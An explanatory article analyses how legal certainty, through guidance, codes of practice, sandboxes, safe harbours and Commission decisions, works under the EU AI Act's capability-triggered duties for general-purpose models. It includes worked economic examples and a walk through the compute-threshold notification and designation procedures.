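# Safe harbours, advance rulings and codes of practice under capability-triggered AI rules

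## Why do firms want legal certainty before an AI model's capabilities are measured?

Some laws on artificial intelligence place their heaviest duties on the most capable models. These duties are capability-triggered, meaning that they apply because of what a model can do, whether a regulator tests this directly or presumes it from a proxy such as the computing power used in training. The leading example of such a law is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under these rules, a developer may not know which duties apply until it has spent its training budget, because it can test the finished model only after training. Legislators and regulators can give firms some certainty earlier through measures ranging from published guidance to safe harbours, which shield a firm from some or all liability or penalties if it meets stated conditions.

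A developer planning a large training run has to reserve computing capacity, find people to run evaluations, decide how heavily to guard the model against theft, and choose a launch date that customers will plan around, all months before the model exists. These decisions depend partly on the law, so the developer wants to know whether the strict duties will apply to the model at all (the coverage question) and whether the measures it plans will satisfy those duties (the compliance question). It may be able to answer one question but not the other. For example, a developer whose model is plainly among the most advanced knows that the rules cover it, but may still have little idea whether its evaluations are good enough.

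### The EU rules in outline

The AI Act calls a model general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks and other firms can build it into many products. That definition includes no test that a developer could run, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps a computer performs) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that meets both criteria but can do only a narrow job, such as transcribing speech, is not general-purpose.

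Under *Article 53* of the Act, in the text that the Commission keeps online, every provider of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. ("Provider" is the Act's word for the firm that places the model on the market.) Providers must also keep technical documentation and inform the firms that build on the model, unless they release it under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, architecture and usage information. A stricter tier covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, or systemic-risk models for short, and the open-source exemption does not extend to them. *Article 55* adds four duties for their providers:

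- to evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, release or use;
- to track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, without undue delay;
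- to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises all of this. According to the timetable on the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, the duties have applied since 2 August 2025, while the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before the first of those dates have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, concerns the delay of separate duties for high-risk AI systems. It does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare explained in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

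*Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and requires the Commission to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. For a developer with 20 billion euros in annual sales, the cap is 600 million euros. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations of the two companies could open as early as December 2026.

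### Capability is the test, compute only a presumption

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act puts a model in the stricter tier if it has high-impact capabilities, defined as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Training compute is only evidence of such capabilities. If a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that it has them, and a developer that disagrees must provide the evidence against it. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes the figure as an initial threshold, to be adjusted as hardware and algorithms improve and supplemented with capability benchmarks.

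Compute is an attractive trigger because a firm can calculate it in advance. For a standard language model, engineers approximate it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes in training. The developer knows both inputs when it plans the run. With 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, the result is 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the 10^25 threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that capability, by contrast, generally cannot be measured until after training, and that even then good benchmarks for general-purpose models are notoriously hard to build. Developers can forecast benchmark scores from smaller runs, and the Commission accepts these forecasts as evidence, but they can be wrong.

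A rule based on compute alone would let developers know at the planning stage whether a model is covered. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, came close to such a rule. Until the Department of Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, the order's reporting duties applied to general-purpose models only if their training used more than 10^26 operations, so a developer could tell its status from its training plan. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated as better algorithms let developers build highly capable models with less compute than the threshold.

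The EU's drafters kept the capability test partly to catch those models, so staying under 10^25 FLOP is no safe harbour. The Commission may also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it judges equivalent. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should designate ESM3, a protein model, because it could help with certain stages of creating a biological threat. ESM3 was trained with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. It would first have to count as general-purpose, which is not obvious for a model that specialises in proteins. The Commission has also said, in its published answers to common questions about the Act, that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in a designation. Developers often work on both after the main training run, well after they have fixed the budget.

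Even the meaning of the test is disputed. In its guidelines, the Commission places a model in the tier as soon as it has high-impact capabilities. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) defends a narrower reading, under which the model must also present a systemic risk as the Act defines it. The two readings may differ little in practice, because a provider can in any case argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no such risk. The difference is largely in who bears the burden of proof. A developer planning a training run would be wise to assume the Commission's reading, since the Commission enforces these rules, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

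The standard of comparison also changes. The Commission does not treat "the most advanced models" as a fixed level, and the most advanced models at launch may be well ahead of those at the time of planning. A developer's status therefore depends partly on what its competitors release in the meantime.

This matters more because the duties can begin long before the test results are in. The Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run, the main run that builds the model's general abilities, and expects providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate risks throughout that lifecycle. It also expects developers to estimate compute before the run starts and, if the estimate crosses the threshold, to notify the Commission within two weeks, as *Article 52* requires. A firm that puts off its security work until the evaluations come back may have been in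 breach since some point during training.

A firm could be certain that the rules cover it and still not know how to comply. Article 55 requires "adequate" cybersecurity, but a security team cannot tell from that word which controls to buy. A developer also cannot be sure that an evaluation method chosen at the planning stage will still reflect the state of the art at release. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes how uncertain scope leads some firms to spend too much out of caution and others to do too little unintentionally and face punishment. Uncertain scope also weakens public protection and increases litigation. Vague standards of conduct plausibly have the same effects.

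### The tools, from weakest to strongest

Guidance is a regulator's published interpretation of the law. The Commission's 2025 guidelines answer much of the coverage question, and the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. But they do not bind providers, and the Commission may amend or withdraw them.

Pre-consultation is contact with the regulator before release that yields advice but no binding decision. The AI Office encourages informal cooperation while a model is still in training. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, an answer on its website, the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" a first tool of choice and says the AI Office may turn to its formal powers if the talks are not sufficient. Because a fine requires intent or negligence, a firm that followed advice from such a dialogue could cite it in its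 defence, though Article 101 does not make following advice a defence. How much advice firms can get depends partly on staffing. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the AI Office had 145 people in July 2026, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team.

A code of practice sets out concrete measures a firm may adopt to show that it complies. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, dated 10 July 2025, is voluntary, and a developer can become a signatory by signing all or part of it. Signing and following the Code is a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but it does not create a presumption of conformity.

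Under that presumption, which is the next step up, the law treats a firm that follows a recognised standard as compliant unless someone shows otherwise. In the AI Act, the presumption attaches to harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the Commission requests and then lists in the EU's Official Journal. It applies only to the extent that the standard covers the duty in question. It favours the developer, unlike the compute presumption.

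A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which a firm develops or tests a product under an agreed plan. Under Article 57(12) of the EU AI Act (reproduced by the law firm activemind.legal), authorities cannot impose administrative fines under the Act on participants that keep to the plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. Participants remain liable for damage to third parties.

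An advance ruling is a regulator's decision, made before a firm acts, on how the law applies to the facts the firm has stated. The closest thing in the EU's rules for general-purpose AI is a Commission decision that accepts a developer's arguments that its model should not be in the systemic-risk tier. The Commission can reverse that decision if the facts change substantially or prove to have been incomplete or misleading.

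Full immunity would bar every legal consequence for conduct that meets a statute's conditions. The AI Act offers general-purpose developers nothing of the kind.

The order is rough, because the tools protect against different things. Fines are the most visible risk. The Commission can also order a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For a firm that earns most of its revenue from one model, a recall could cost more than the maximum fine. Private claims for damages arise under liability law, to which the Commission's guidelines expressly do not apply. Companies that build products on a model can also report an alleged breach of Articles 53 to 55 to the Commission, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Such a complaint may lead to an investigation, but it is separate from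 a claim for damages.

| Tool | Question it answers | Whom it binds | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Mostly coverage | No one formally, though the Commission says it will enforce on this reading | Fines, corrective orders, private claims |
| Pre-consultation | Either, as advice only | No one | Fines, corrective orders, private claims |
| Code of practice | Compliance | No one outright; the Commission focuses its monitoring on whether signatories keep to it | Fines (possibly lower), corrective orders, private claims |
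| Presumption of conformity | Compliance, as far as the standard reaches | The regulator, until someone shows the contrary | Fines and orders over duties outside the standard or after a successful rebuttal; private claims |
| Sandbox relief | Compliance, within the agreed plan | The authorities, as regards fines | Corrective orders, private claims |
| Advance ruling | Either, depending on what the firm asks | The regulator that gave it, on the facts stated | Fines and orders if the facts were wrong or have changed; private claims |
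| Full immunity | Neither; it removes the consequences instead | Regulators and courts | Only conduct outside the statute's conditions |

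## When does a safe harbour work better than an uncertain rule?

Lawyers and economists call a duty to maintain "adequate" cybersecurity a standard, because regulators and courts decide what it requires only after a developer has acted. Officials decide what a rule requires in advance, as when they set a speed limit of 70 miles per hour rather than require drivers to keep to a reasonable speed. This section calls standards in this sense "vague duties", since harmonised standards, despite their name, are closer to rules. A safe harbour adds a rule to a vague duty, and the duty still applies to firms that do not meet the rule's conditions.

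*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) is the classic economic treatment of this choice. Rules typically cost more to create, because officials have to work out the right conduct in advance. Vague duties cost more to use, because each firm has to predict how a court will read the duty, and the court then has to decide what it required of past conduct. Kaplow adds that firms are more likely to act in line with the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

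On cost alone, detailed rules look less attractive for frontier AI than for, say, income tax. Officials pay to write a rule once, and it saves more money when more firms would otherwise each pay for their own legal analysis. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, as Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Principles to Rules*, and rules about a fast-moving technology need frequent rewriting. Kaplow treats timing and complexity as separate questions, and a rule whose content is fixed early can still be long and complicated. Schuett and colleagues note that companies may spend a great deal on checking themselves against a long list of technical requirements, while some broad principles are fairly easy to follow. The better argument for a safe harbour is about how uncertainty affects firms' conduct.

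### Why uncertainty can produce too much care or too little

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, modelled a firm that must choose its conduct before it knows where a court will draw the line. The firm picks a level of risk x, which benefits the firm and causes expected harm L(x) to others. F(x) is the chance that the court draws the line below x, in which case the firm pays for all the harm. The best level for society, x*, is the one at which the firm's benefit exceeds the harm by the most. At that level, the firm's expected gain from taking slightly more risk is

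[1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*) − F′(x*) × L(x*)

where a prime marks a rate of change. If the result is positive, the firm takes more risk than it should. If it is negative, the firm is too cautious.

The term before the minus sign is the added harm the firm expects to leave with other people, because it may escape liability. This pushes it towards too little care. The term after the minus sign, the added chance of a breach multiplied by the entire bill, pushes the firm towards too much care, since a little more care might let it avoid paying anything.

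Calfee and Craswell describe a plausible case in which firms are likely to take too much care even though the courts' errors fall evenly on either side of the correct standard. The effect of uncertainty depends heavily on how much the penalty jumps when a firm falls short of the standard. If a firm in breach pays only for the harm beyond what the law allowed, a narrow breach costs almost nothing, and in their model uncertainty then leads only to too little care. AI developers may well face a large jump. For instance, an order to withdraw a model from the market could cost a developer that narrowly missed the standard about as much as one that missed it by a wide margin.

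Uncertainty also costs firms money even when it hardly changes their conduct. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, the legal scholars Baker and Raskolnikov explain that a firm already taking its preferred level of care gains little from a slight adjustment, while a greater risk of the regulator's disapproval directly reduces its profits. In a 2017 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they link this harm to targeted enforcement, in which regulators are more likely to act against larger departures from the law. They think this is why large, well-advised companies will accept less favourable rules as long as the rules are clear.

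### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer can spend €10, €20, €30 or €40 million on care, and each extra €10 million reduces the expected harm to other people by less than the last. If the regulator investigates, it may find that the developer breached a vague duty. This is less likely the more the developer spends on care, but the penalty is always €60 million. The developer minimises its own costs and considers harm to others only as far as the law makes it pay.

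| Spending on care | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Chance of a breach finding, if investigated | Developer's cost, every case investigated | Developer's cost, one case in four investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 70 | 0.9 | 64 | 23.5 |
| 20 | 35 | 55 | 0.5 | 50 | 27.5 |
| 30 | 28 | 58 | 0.2 | 42 | 33 |
| 40 | 25 | 65 | 0.05 | 43 | 40.75 |

The total cost to society is care plus harm, since the penalty only moves money from the developer to the state. This total is lowest when the developer spends 20 on care. But if the regulator investigates every case, a developer that spends 20 also expects to pay 30 in penalties (half of 60), which brings its costs to 50. Spending another 10 on care cuts the expected penalty to 12 and the developer's costs to 42. The developer therefore spends 30, although the extra 10 of care prevents only 7 of harm.

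If the regulator investigates only one case in four, every expected penalty falls to a quarter. The developer now does best by spending 10 and risking a penalty, at a total expected cost of 23.5, and expected harm rises to 60. The wording of the duty and the way the regulator applies it in an investigation are unchanged.

Now suppose the regulator promises not to penalise any developer that spends at least 20. This corrects both overspending and underspending. A developer that spends 20 faces no penalty, so its total cost is 20. This is cheaper than spending more, and also cheaper than spending 10 and risking a penalty, even if the regulator investigates only one case in four.

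Legislators could instead try to correct the penalty. For a fixed fine, Calfee and Craswell show that the right amount is the added harm from slightly more risk, divided by the added chance of punishment. In the example, a fine between about 25 and 33 would lead the developer to spend 20 if the regulator investigated every case. If it investigated one case in four, the fine would have to be between 100 and 133. Traditional advice in the economics of deterrence was to divide the whole harm by the chance of punishment. With one case in four investigated, that gives a fine of 280 (35 divided by 0.125), which would lead the developer to spend 40, twice the right amount.

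To choose the fine well, legislators would need to know how often the regulator will investigate and how it will rule at each level of care. A safe harbour depends much less on these things. In the example, it works if the regulator investigates more than about 19% of cases, whereas the vague duty with a penalty of 60 produces the right level of care only if the regulator investigates between about 42% and 56%. But the regulator must know that 20 is the right level.

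The example also fits what Baker and Raskolnikov describe. If the regulator investigates every case, the vague duty costs the developer at least 42, so it would accept a safe harbour that required it to spend 40. If the regulator investigates one case in four, the developer expects to pay only 23.5 and would ignore a harbour that cost more. A regulator can therefore demand more inside a safe harbour when it enforces the law outside it more firmly.

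### When a safe harbour makes things worse

If the regulator sets the harbour at 10, the developer spends 10, however strict enforcement is otherwise. If every case is investigated, the total cost to society is 70. Under the vague duty alone, the developer would have spent 30 and the total would have been 58. Spending 30 is too much care, but the waste is small compared with the harm that the low harbour allows.

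A harbour set at the right level can also go out of date. Suppose that models become more capable and expected harm rises to 120, 80, 50 or 30 at the four levels of spending. The best level is now 40, where the total cost is 70. A developer protected by the old harbour still spends 20, for a total of 100. Under the vague duty with full investigation it would have spent 30, for a total of 80, assuming that regulators and courts are no stricter than before. If they came to expect more care as the danger grew, which a vague duty allows without any change in its text, the developer might well spend 40.

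| Situation | Spending (and total cost to society), every case investigated | Spending (and total cost to society), one case in four investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Vague duty alone | 30 (58) | 10 (70) |
| Safe harbour at 20 | 20 (55) | 20 (55) |
| Safe harbour at 10 | 10 (70) | 10 (70) |
| Harm has grown, vague duty alone | 30 (80) | 10 (130) |
| Harm has grown, harbour still at 20 | 20 (100) | 20 (100) |
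| Harm has grown, harbour raised to 40 | 40 (70) | 10 (130) |

Under weak enforcement, however, an out-of-date harbour at 20 is better than the vague duty, because without it the developer would spend only 10. Raising the harbour to 40 makes the developer spend less, because it gives up the harbour's protection and goes back to spending 10. A regulator that updates a safe harbour without the means to pursue firms outside it may end up with less care than before.

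### What a good safe harbour needs

The regulator has to set the level well, which takes knowledge it may not have. Schuett and colleagues advise policymakers to write highly specific requirements only if they understand the risks well and know which conduct would reduce them. In 2024 they judged that these conditions were mostly unmet for frontier AI. There were no best practices yet for testing models for dangerous capabilities, and experts disagreed widely about which safeguards would be adequate for which capabilities. That judgement is two years old and may now be too pessimistic for some duties, but the test still seems right.

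American nuclear regulation shows the risk of writing detailed rules too early. Regulators began with specific requirements for power plants, which seemed overly burdensome yet did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident. From the 1990s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved towards broader principles. Schuett and colleagues note that nuclear regulators started out with more expertise than the industry because the US military had developed the technology. AI regulators lack that advantage, since most of the expertise is in the companies.

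This makes it hard to decide who should write the conditions. The developers know most about what works, but they also gain most from a harbour at 10. Schuett and colleagues recommend leaving more of the detail to the regulator if industry dominates the body that would otherwise write it. They also argue that officials can judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate much more easily than they can specify good practices. It might therefore be sensible for developers to propose conditions and for the regulator to approve, tighten or reject them, though its officials would still need to be able to recognise a weak proposal.

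The conditions have to keep pace with the technology, and how quickly they can be revised also depends on who writes them. Legislation usually takes longest to change, but technical standards can also be slow, especially if many parties have to agree. An expiry date would stop an old harbour from lasting indefinitely, but the developer would then be back under the vague duty, which in the example is an improvement only if enforcement is strong. The EU Code of Practice instead ties many of its measures to the state of the art, which keeps them current but brings back some of the uncertainty. Frequent revision also gives developers less certainty when they plan a training run, since the harbour may change halfway through it.

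Finally, the regulator must be able to check whether a firm has met the conditions. In the example, a developer could spend 10 and claim to have spent 20. It would save 10 and risk a penalty of 60, so the false claim is profitable unless the regulator detects at least one in six. Specific conditions are usually easier to check, because officials only have to establish whether the firm did what it says. But firms can meet a condition without achieving its purpose. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the carmaker fitted diesel cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests but not on the road. A developer could do something similar with an AI evaluation that has a fixed procedure and pass mark, by training its model to pass the test while doing little about the underlying risk.

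These conditions are easier to meet for some duties than for others, so each duty should be assessed separately. Schuett and colleagues apply their test to nine safety practices individually. They find that policymakers can already specify which categories of information developers should report about their models. For now, they would keep other requirements abstract, including those for training data controls and for internal policies that link a model's capabilities to safeguards. A safe harbour for reporting would be fairly easy to write and check, but one for reducing risk to an acceptable level would be much harder, because it would have to define acceptable risk for models that do not yet exist.

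### How much protection should compliance bring?

So far the developer has had to decide only how much care to take. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) adds the decision whether to enter the market. In its model, some firms need precautions and others are safe without them, and courts sometimes confuse the two after an accident. Safe firms therefore risk liability, and some stay out. A regulator that classifies firms in advance can lead them to enter, even if it also makes mistakes. But this argument assumes that society gains more from the firms' activity than the firms earn.

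Schwartzstein and Shleifer find that the right level of protection depends on whether firms that take no precautions still benefit society on balance. If they do, compliance should remove liability altogether. If they do not, compliance should only reduce the damages, because the regulator will pass some unsafe firms by mistake and the remaining liability discourages some of them from operating. If the regulator never passed an unsafe firm, full protection would be right in either case. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that full protection might suit some medicines with very high social benefits, but not cars or aeroplanes.

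With the earlier figures and harm at its original level, a safe harbour can leave society better or worse off. Suppose a model is worth 60 to society, but its developer can earn only 30 from it. Under the vague duty with full investigation, the developer faces costs of at least 42 and abandons the project. With a safe harbour at 20, it goes ahead, and society gains 5 after the costs of care and harm. If the same model were worth only 30 to society, the developer would still go ahead under the harbour, because it pays for the care but not for the remaining harm, and society would lose 25.

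Schwartzstein and Shleifer wrote about damages after accidents rather than regulatory fines, but their reasoning carries over fairly well. Frontier models may bring large benefits that their developers do not capture, which favours protecting developers from penalties. Some models could also cause very large harm if their safeguards failed, and a regulator could easily misjudge them. For such models, a reduced penalty seems better than full immunity. It gives the developer a reason to meet the safe harbour's conditions, but the developer still faces some penalty if the model turns out to be dangerous.

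### Will firms do only the minimum?

A developer inside a safe harbour has no legal reason to do more than the conditions require. Schuett and colleagues count this among the weaknesses of specific rules. Firms may tick boxes and look for loopholes, and they have little incentive to invent better ways of complying. This matters more in AI than in a mature industry, because many safety methods are still new and developers are best placed to improve them. A developer that finds a cheaper or more effective safeguard can use it at once under a broad principle, but under a safe harbour it might have to keep using the listed measure to stay protected.

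Doing the minimum can benefit society. When the developer in the example goes from 30 to 20 under a well-set harbour, society saves 10 in care and bears 7 in added harm. The objection is stronger if the harbour's conditions are too lax or out of date. Even then, the harbour has to be compared with what the firm would do under the vague duty, which depends on enforcement. A developer that expects an investigation may do more under a vague duty than any list would have required. If investigations are rare, it may do less than even a fairly poor list would require. Reputation and the developer's own concern about risk may also lead it to take more care, with or without a safe harbour.

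Schuett and colleagues recognise this dependence. They recommend that policymakers start with broad principles, but only together with close oversight by regulators and third parties and an urgent effort to build up regulators' expertise. They suggest that some regulators could work permanently in developers' offices. Principles without that oversight would put developers in the right-hand column of the table, where they spend 10. The AI Office would probably find it hard to staff this supervision, though it has to watch only a few developers.

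The group also assumes that frontier developers are rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty, which weakens the case for giving them more certainty. This is plausible for the largest companies, but less so for a smaller developer that crosses a capability threshold for the first time and has no large legal department. The group accepts that a more rule-based approach might be better if adequate safety measures existed and officials could put them into words, if people outside the companies could innovate about as well as those inside, and if legal certainty were a key policy aim. It did not think these conditions held in 2024, but expected that the regime should become more rule-based as best practices emerged.

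A regulator can offer a safe harbour for some duties and not others. For example, it can protect developers that follow a set procedure for reporting incidents while keeping the vague duty to assess and reduce risks. Developers would then still have a legal reason to look for better safeguards, but they would remain uncertain about the duties that probably cost them the most.

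## Can a developer learn before release whether the strictest EU duties apply?

A developer has to know which duties apply to its model before it can use any safe harbour. To find out whether the EU's stricter tier applies, it follows a procedure in Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act that starts with its own estimate of the model's training compute. The Commission can decide before release, but only for a model that meets the Act's condition for the tier, and it has no deadline.

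### Estimating the compute

The presumption of high-impact capabilities depends on cumulative training compute. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission asks developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, unless that data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety evaluations and exploratory research that improved the model only through what its staff learned. A developer that trains a small model on the outputs of a larger "parent" model, known as distillation, does not count the compute used to train the parent.

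The figures in this tally are invented.

| Stage | Compute (FLOP) | Counts towards the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training: 75 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 9.0 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | 0.8 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.7 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Exploratory research | 1.5 × 10^24 | No |
| Safety evaluations | 0.1 × 10^24 | No |
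| Training the parent model | 30 × 10^24 | No |

The pre-training run alone stays below 10^25, but the total that counts is 1.05 × 10^25, so the presumption applies. The developer could anticipate this only by forecasting the later stages before it starts the run. The guidelines' wording apparently allows the developer to bring the total back under the threshold by publishing the synthetic data, although this would not make the model less capable. The parent's compute is not counted, even though much of the small model's ability may come from it.

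Developers can choose how to make the estimate. One method is the formula of six times parameters times tokens. The other works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the average share of that speed used. The Commission's example assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for an Nvidia H100 and 50% utilisation. At those values, 10,000 chips pass 10^25 FLOP after about 23 days.

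A developer's compute estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement. An estimate of 8 × 10^24 is below the threshold, but the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25, so any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24 leaves some doubt. The Commission expects a developer with an estimate under the threshold to keep monitoring its compute during training and for the rest of the model's lifecycle. It treats every version a developer derives from one pre-training run as the same model, so a large round of further training after launch could take an older model over the threshold.

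### Notifying the Commission and contesting the presumption

Once a developer knows that its model will cross the threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. In the notification, the developer gives its estimate of training compute to two significant figures and explains the method. If the developer fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and may fine the developer. The strict duties then apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

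Under Article 52, the developer may argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. In practice, it can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced models and so lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission asks for benchmark results, which can be forecasts if training is not finished. It also strongly advises developers to describe anything else that affects capability, such as the architecture, the training data and techniques, the tools the model will use and the length of text it can handle. The Commission then considers whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, taking into account how far the compute exceeds the threshold. Other things being equal, the developer of a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 floating-point operations therefore has a better chance than the developer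 of one trained with 5 × 10^25.

A developer can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it still poses no systemic risk. This argument looks much harder to win, because the Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a filter that blocks requests for that help counts towards the developer's duty to reduce risk but does not take the model out of the tier. The guidelines contain no example of an argument that would succeed.

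Notifying early can put a developer at a disadvantage because the European Commission considers whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". A developer that notifies before training may therefore have to compare the forecast abilities of a model due in six months with those of models already on the market. A model that will be unremarkable at launch could look advanced when the developer notifies. The Commission says on the AI Act Service Desk, its help site for companies, that it may consider new information after the notification. The developer could then show that other models had caught up, but it would have to wait until they had.

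Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission has to send the developer a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. The Commission gives reasons whether it accepts or rejects the arguments. Its decision can also allow for gaps in the evidence and set conditions for reassessing the model.

The duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. Suppose a developer starts its training run on 1 February and notifies the Commission, with arguments, the same day. It expects to cross the threshold on 1 April and release the model on 1 July. If the Commission accepts the arguments in March, the developer is free of the strict duties before the model crosses the threshold. If it accepts them in June, the duties end the day it informs the developer, but the developer has already paid for two months of compliance. If it has not answered by 1 July, the developer must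 launch under the full duties or wait. If it rejects the arguments, the duties apply from 1 April.

A developer therefore has to plan for the strictest duties even if it expects a decision in its favour. The April date may also be too late, since the Commission separately expects developers of systemic-risk models to manage risks from the start of pre-training. Larger clusters shorten the useful period further, because 100,000 of the chips described above would cross the threshold in little more than two days. A developer that has signed the Code of Practice, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, must also confirm its safety framework within four weeks of notifying, quite possibly before it has an answer.

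### How close does this come to an advance ruling?

An acceptance decision comes fairly close to an advance ruling, because the Commission enforces the duties itself and can base its decision on forecasts. While the decision stands, the developer does not have to meet the strictest duties for that model.

The main weakness is that the European Commission has no fixed deadline for answering. Neither its online text of Article 52 nor the guidelines set one, and neither treats silence as acceptance. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles people to a decision within a reasonable time, but that is too vague for a developer to set a launch date by.

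An acceptance can also be short-lived, because the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission may then reverse its decision. An upgrade that raised the model's scores well above the forecast could count as such a change, because the upgraded version is still legally the same model. The Commission also keeps its power to designate the model later. An acceptance is therefore most reliable for a model that improves little after release, which is rare among commercial models.

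A rejection establishes that the strict duties apply, but a company at the frontier could have worked that out for itself. The procedure matters most to companies that train with more than 10^25 FLOP but remain well behind the leaders. They are the ones that would benefit from a quick decision either way.

Developers appear to have no published precedents to go by. Since 2 August 2025 the Commission has been able to decide on arguments that a model above the threshold should not be classified as systemic-risk, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published any decision accepting or rejecting one, or any designation. It may have kept some decisions confidential. Article 52 also requires it to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but no official list appears to be public. Even a bare list would help, because if a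 well-known model was above the threshold but missing from the list, its developer might well have won its argument.

Developers otherwise have to rely on the guidelines. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes them as providing legal certainty, although they are not legally binding. That description is partly defensible, because the Court of Justice held in *Dansk Rørindustri*, a 2005 competition case, that the Commission may not depart from its own published guidelines on fines without giving good reasons. A developer that followed the 2025 guidelines would probably have a decent argument against a fine. But the Commission has reserved the right to assess each case individually, and if the Court reads the Act differently from the guidelines, the Court's reading prevails.

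### What if the model is below the threshold?

Because the legal test is capability, a distilled model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would seem to belong in the stricter tier as soon as it matched the best models on the market. Yet the Commission states on its Service Desk that developers of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP need not notify it or follow the safety and security duties unless it has designated their model.

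This is useful to a developer that is planning a model, but it only states the Commission's expectations, and Article 51 itself contains no such exemption. A developer below the threshold can talk to the AI Office informally, but the Act gives it no formal way to ask for a binding decision that its model is outside the tier. The procedure for contesting classification is for models that meet the condition in Article 51, so the developer would first have to treat its model as having the capabilities it wants to deny.

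The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts that advises it. In July 2026, the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026) reported that the panel had only recently held its first meeting.

The Commission has to take account of the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act when it decides. The list, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute, which the Commission can also judge from the cost, time or energy of training. A developer can estimate all of these in advance. Less predictable criteria include benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use, and its reach. The Act presumes that reach is high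 once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and a developer can only forecast that number before release. The annex gives no weights for the criteria.

The duties that follow from an Annex XIII designation start when the Commission informs the developer. Designation is therefore less risky than discovering late that the model had crossed the compute threshold, because the developer does not face months of past breaches. It could still be disruptive, since a company might have to set up evaluations, incident reporting and stronger security for a product that customers already use, and the Act sets no transition period for this.

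A developer can ask the Commission to reassess a designation once six months have passed. The request needs objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. The release of much stronger models by competitors seems a plausible new reason, since the tier is for models comparable with the most advanced ones.

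Article 52 gives the right to request reassessment only to developers whose models the Commission has designated under Annex XIII. A developer that crossed the compute threshold and failed to rebut the presumption has no equivalent right, although the decision rejecting its rebuttal may set conditions for reassessment. A model does not leave the tier automatically as it falls behind newer models, so a developer that wants to stop following the strict duties for an ageing model would need the Commission's agreement.

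### When does someone who modifies a model become its provider?

A company that modifies another developer's model can also become a provider, with duties of its own. The Commission treats it as one if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this means the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

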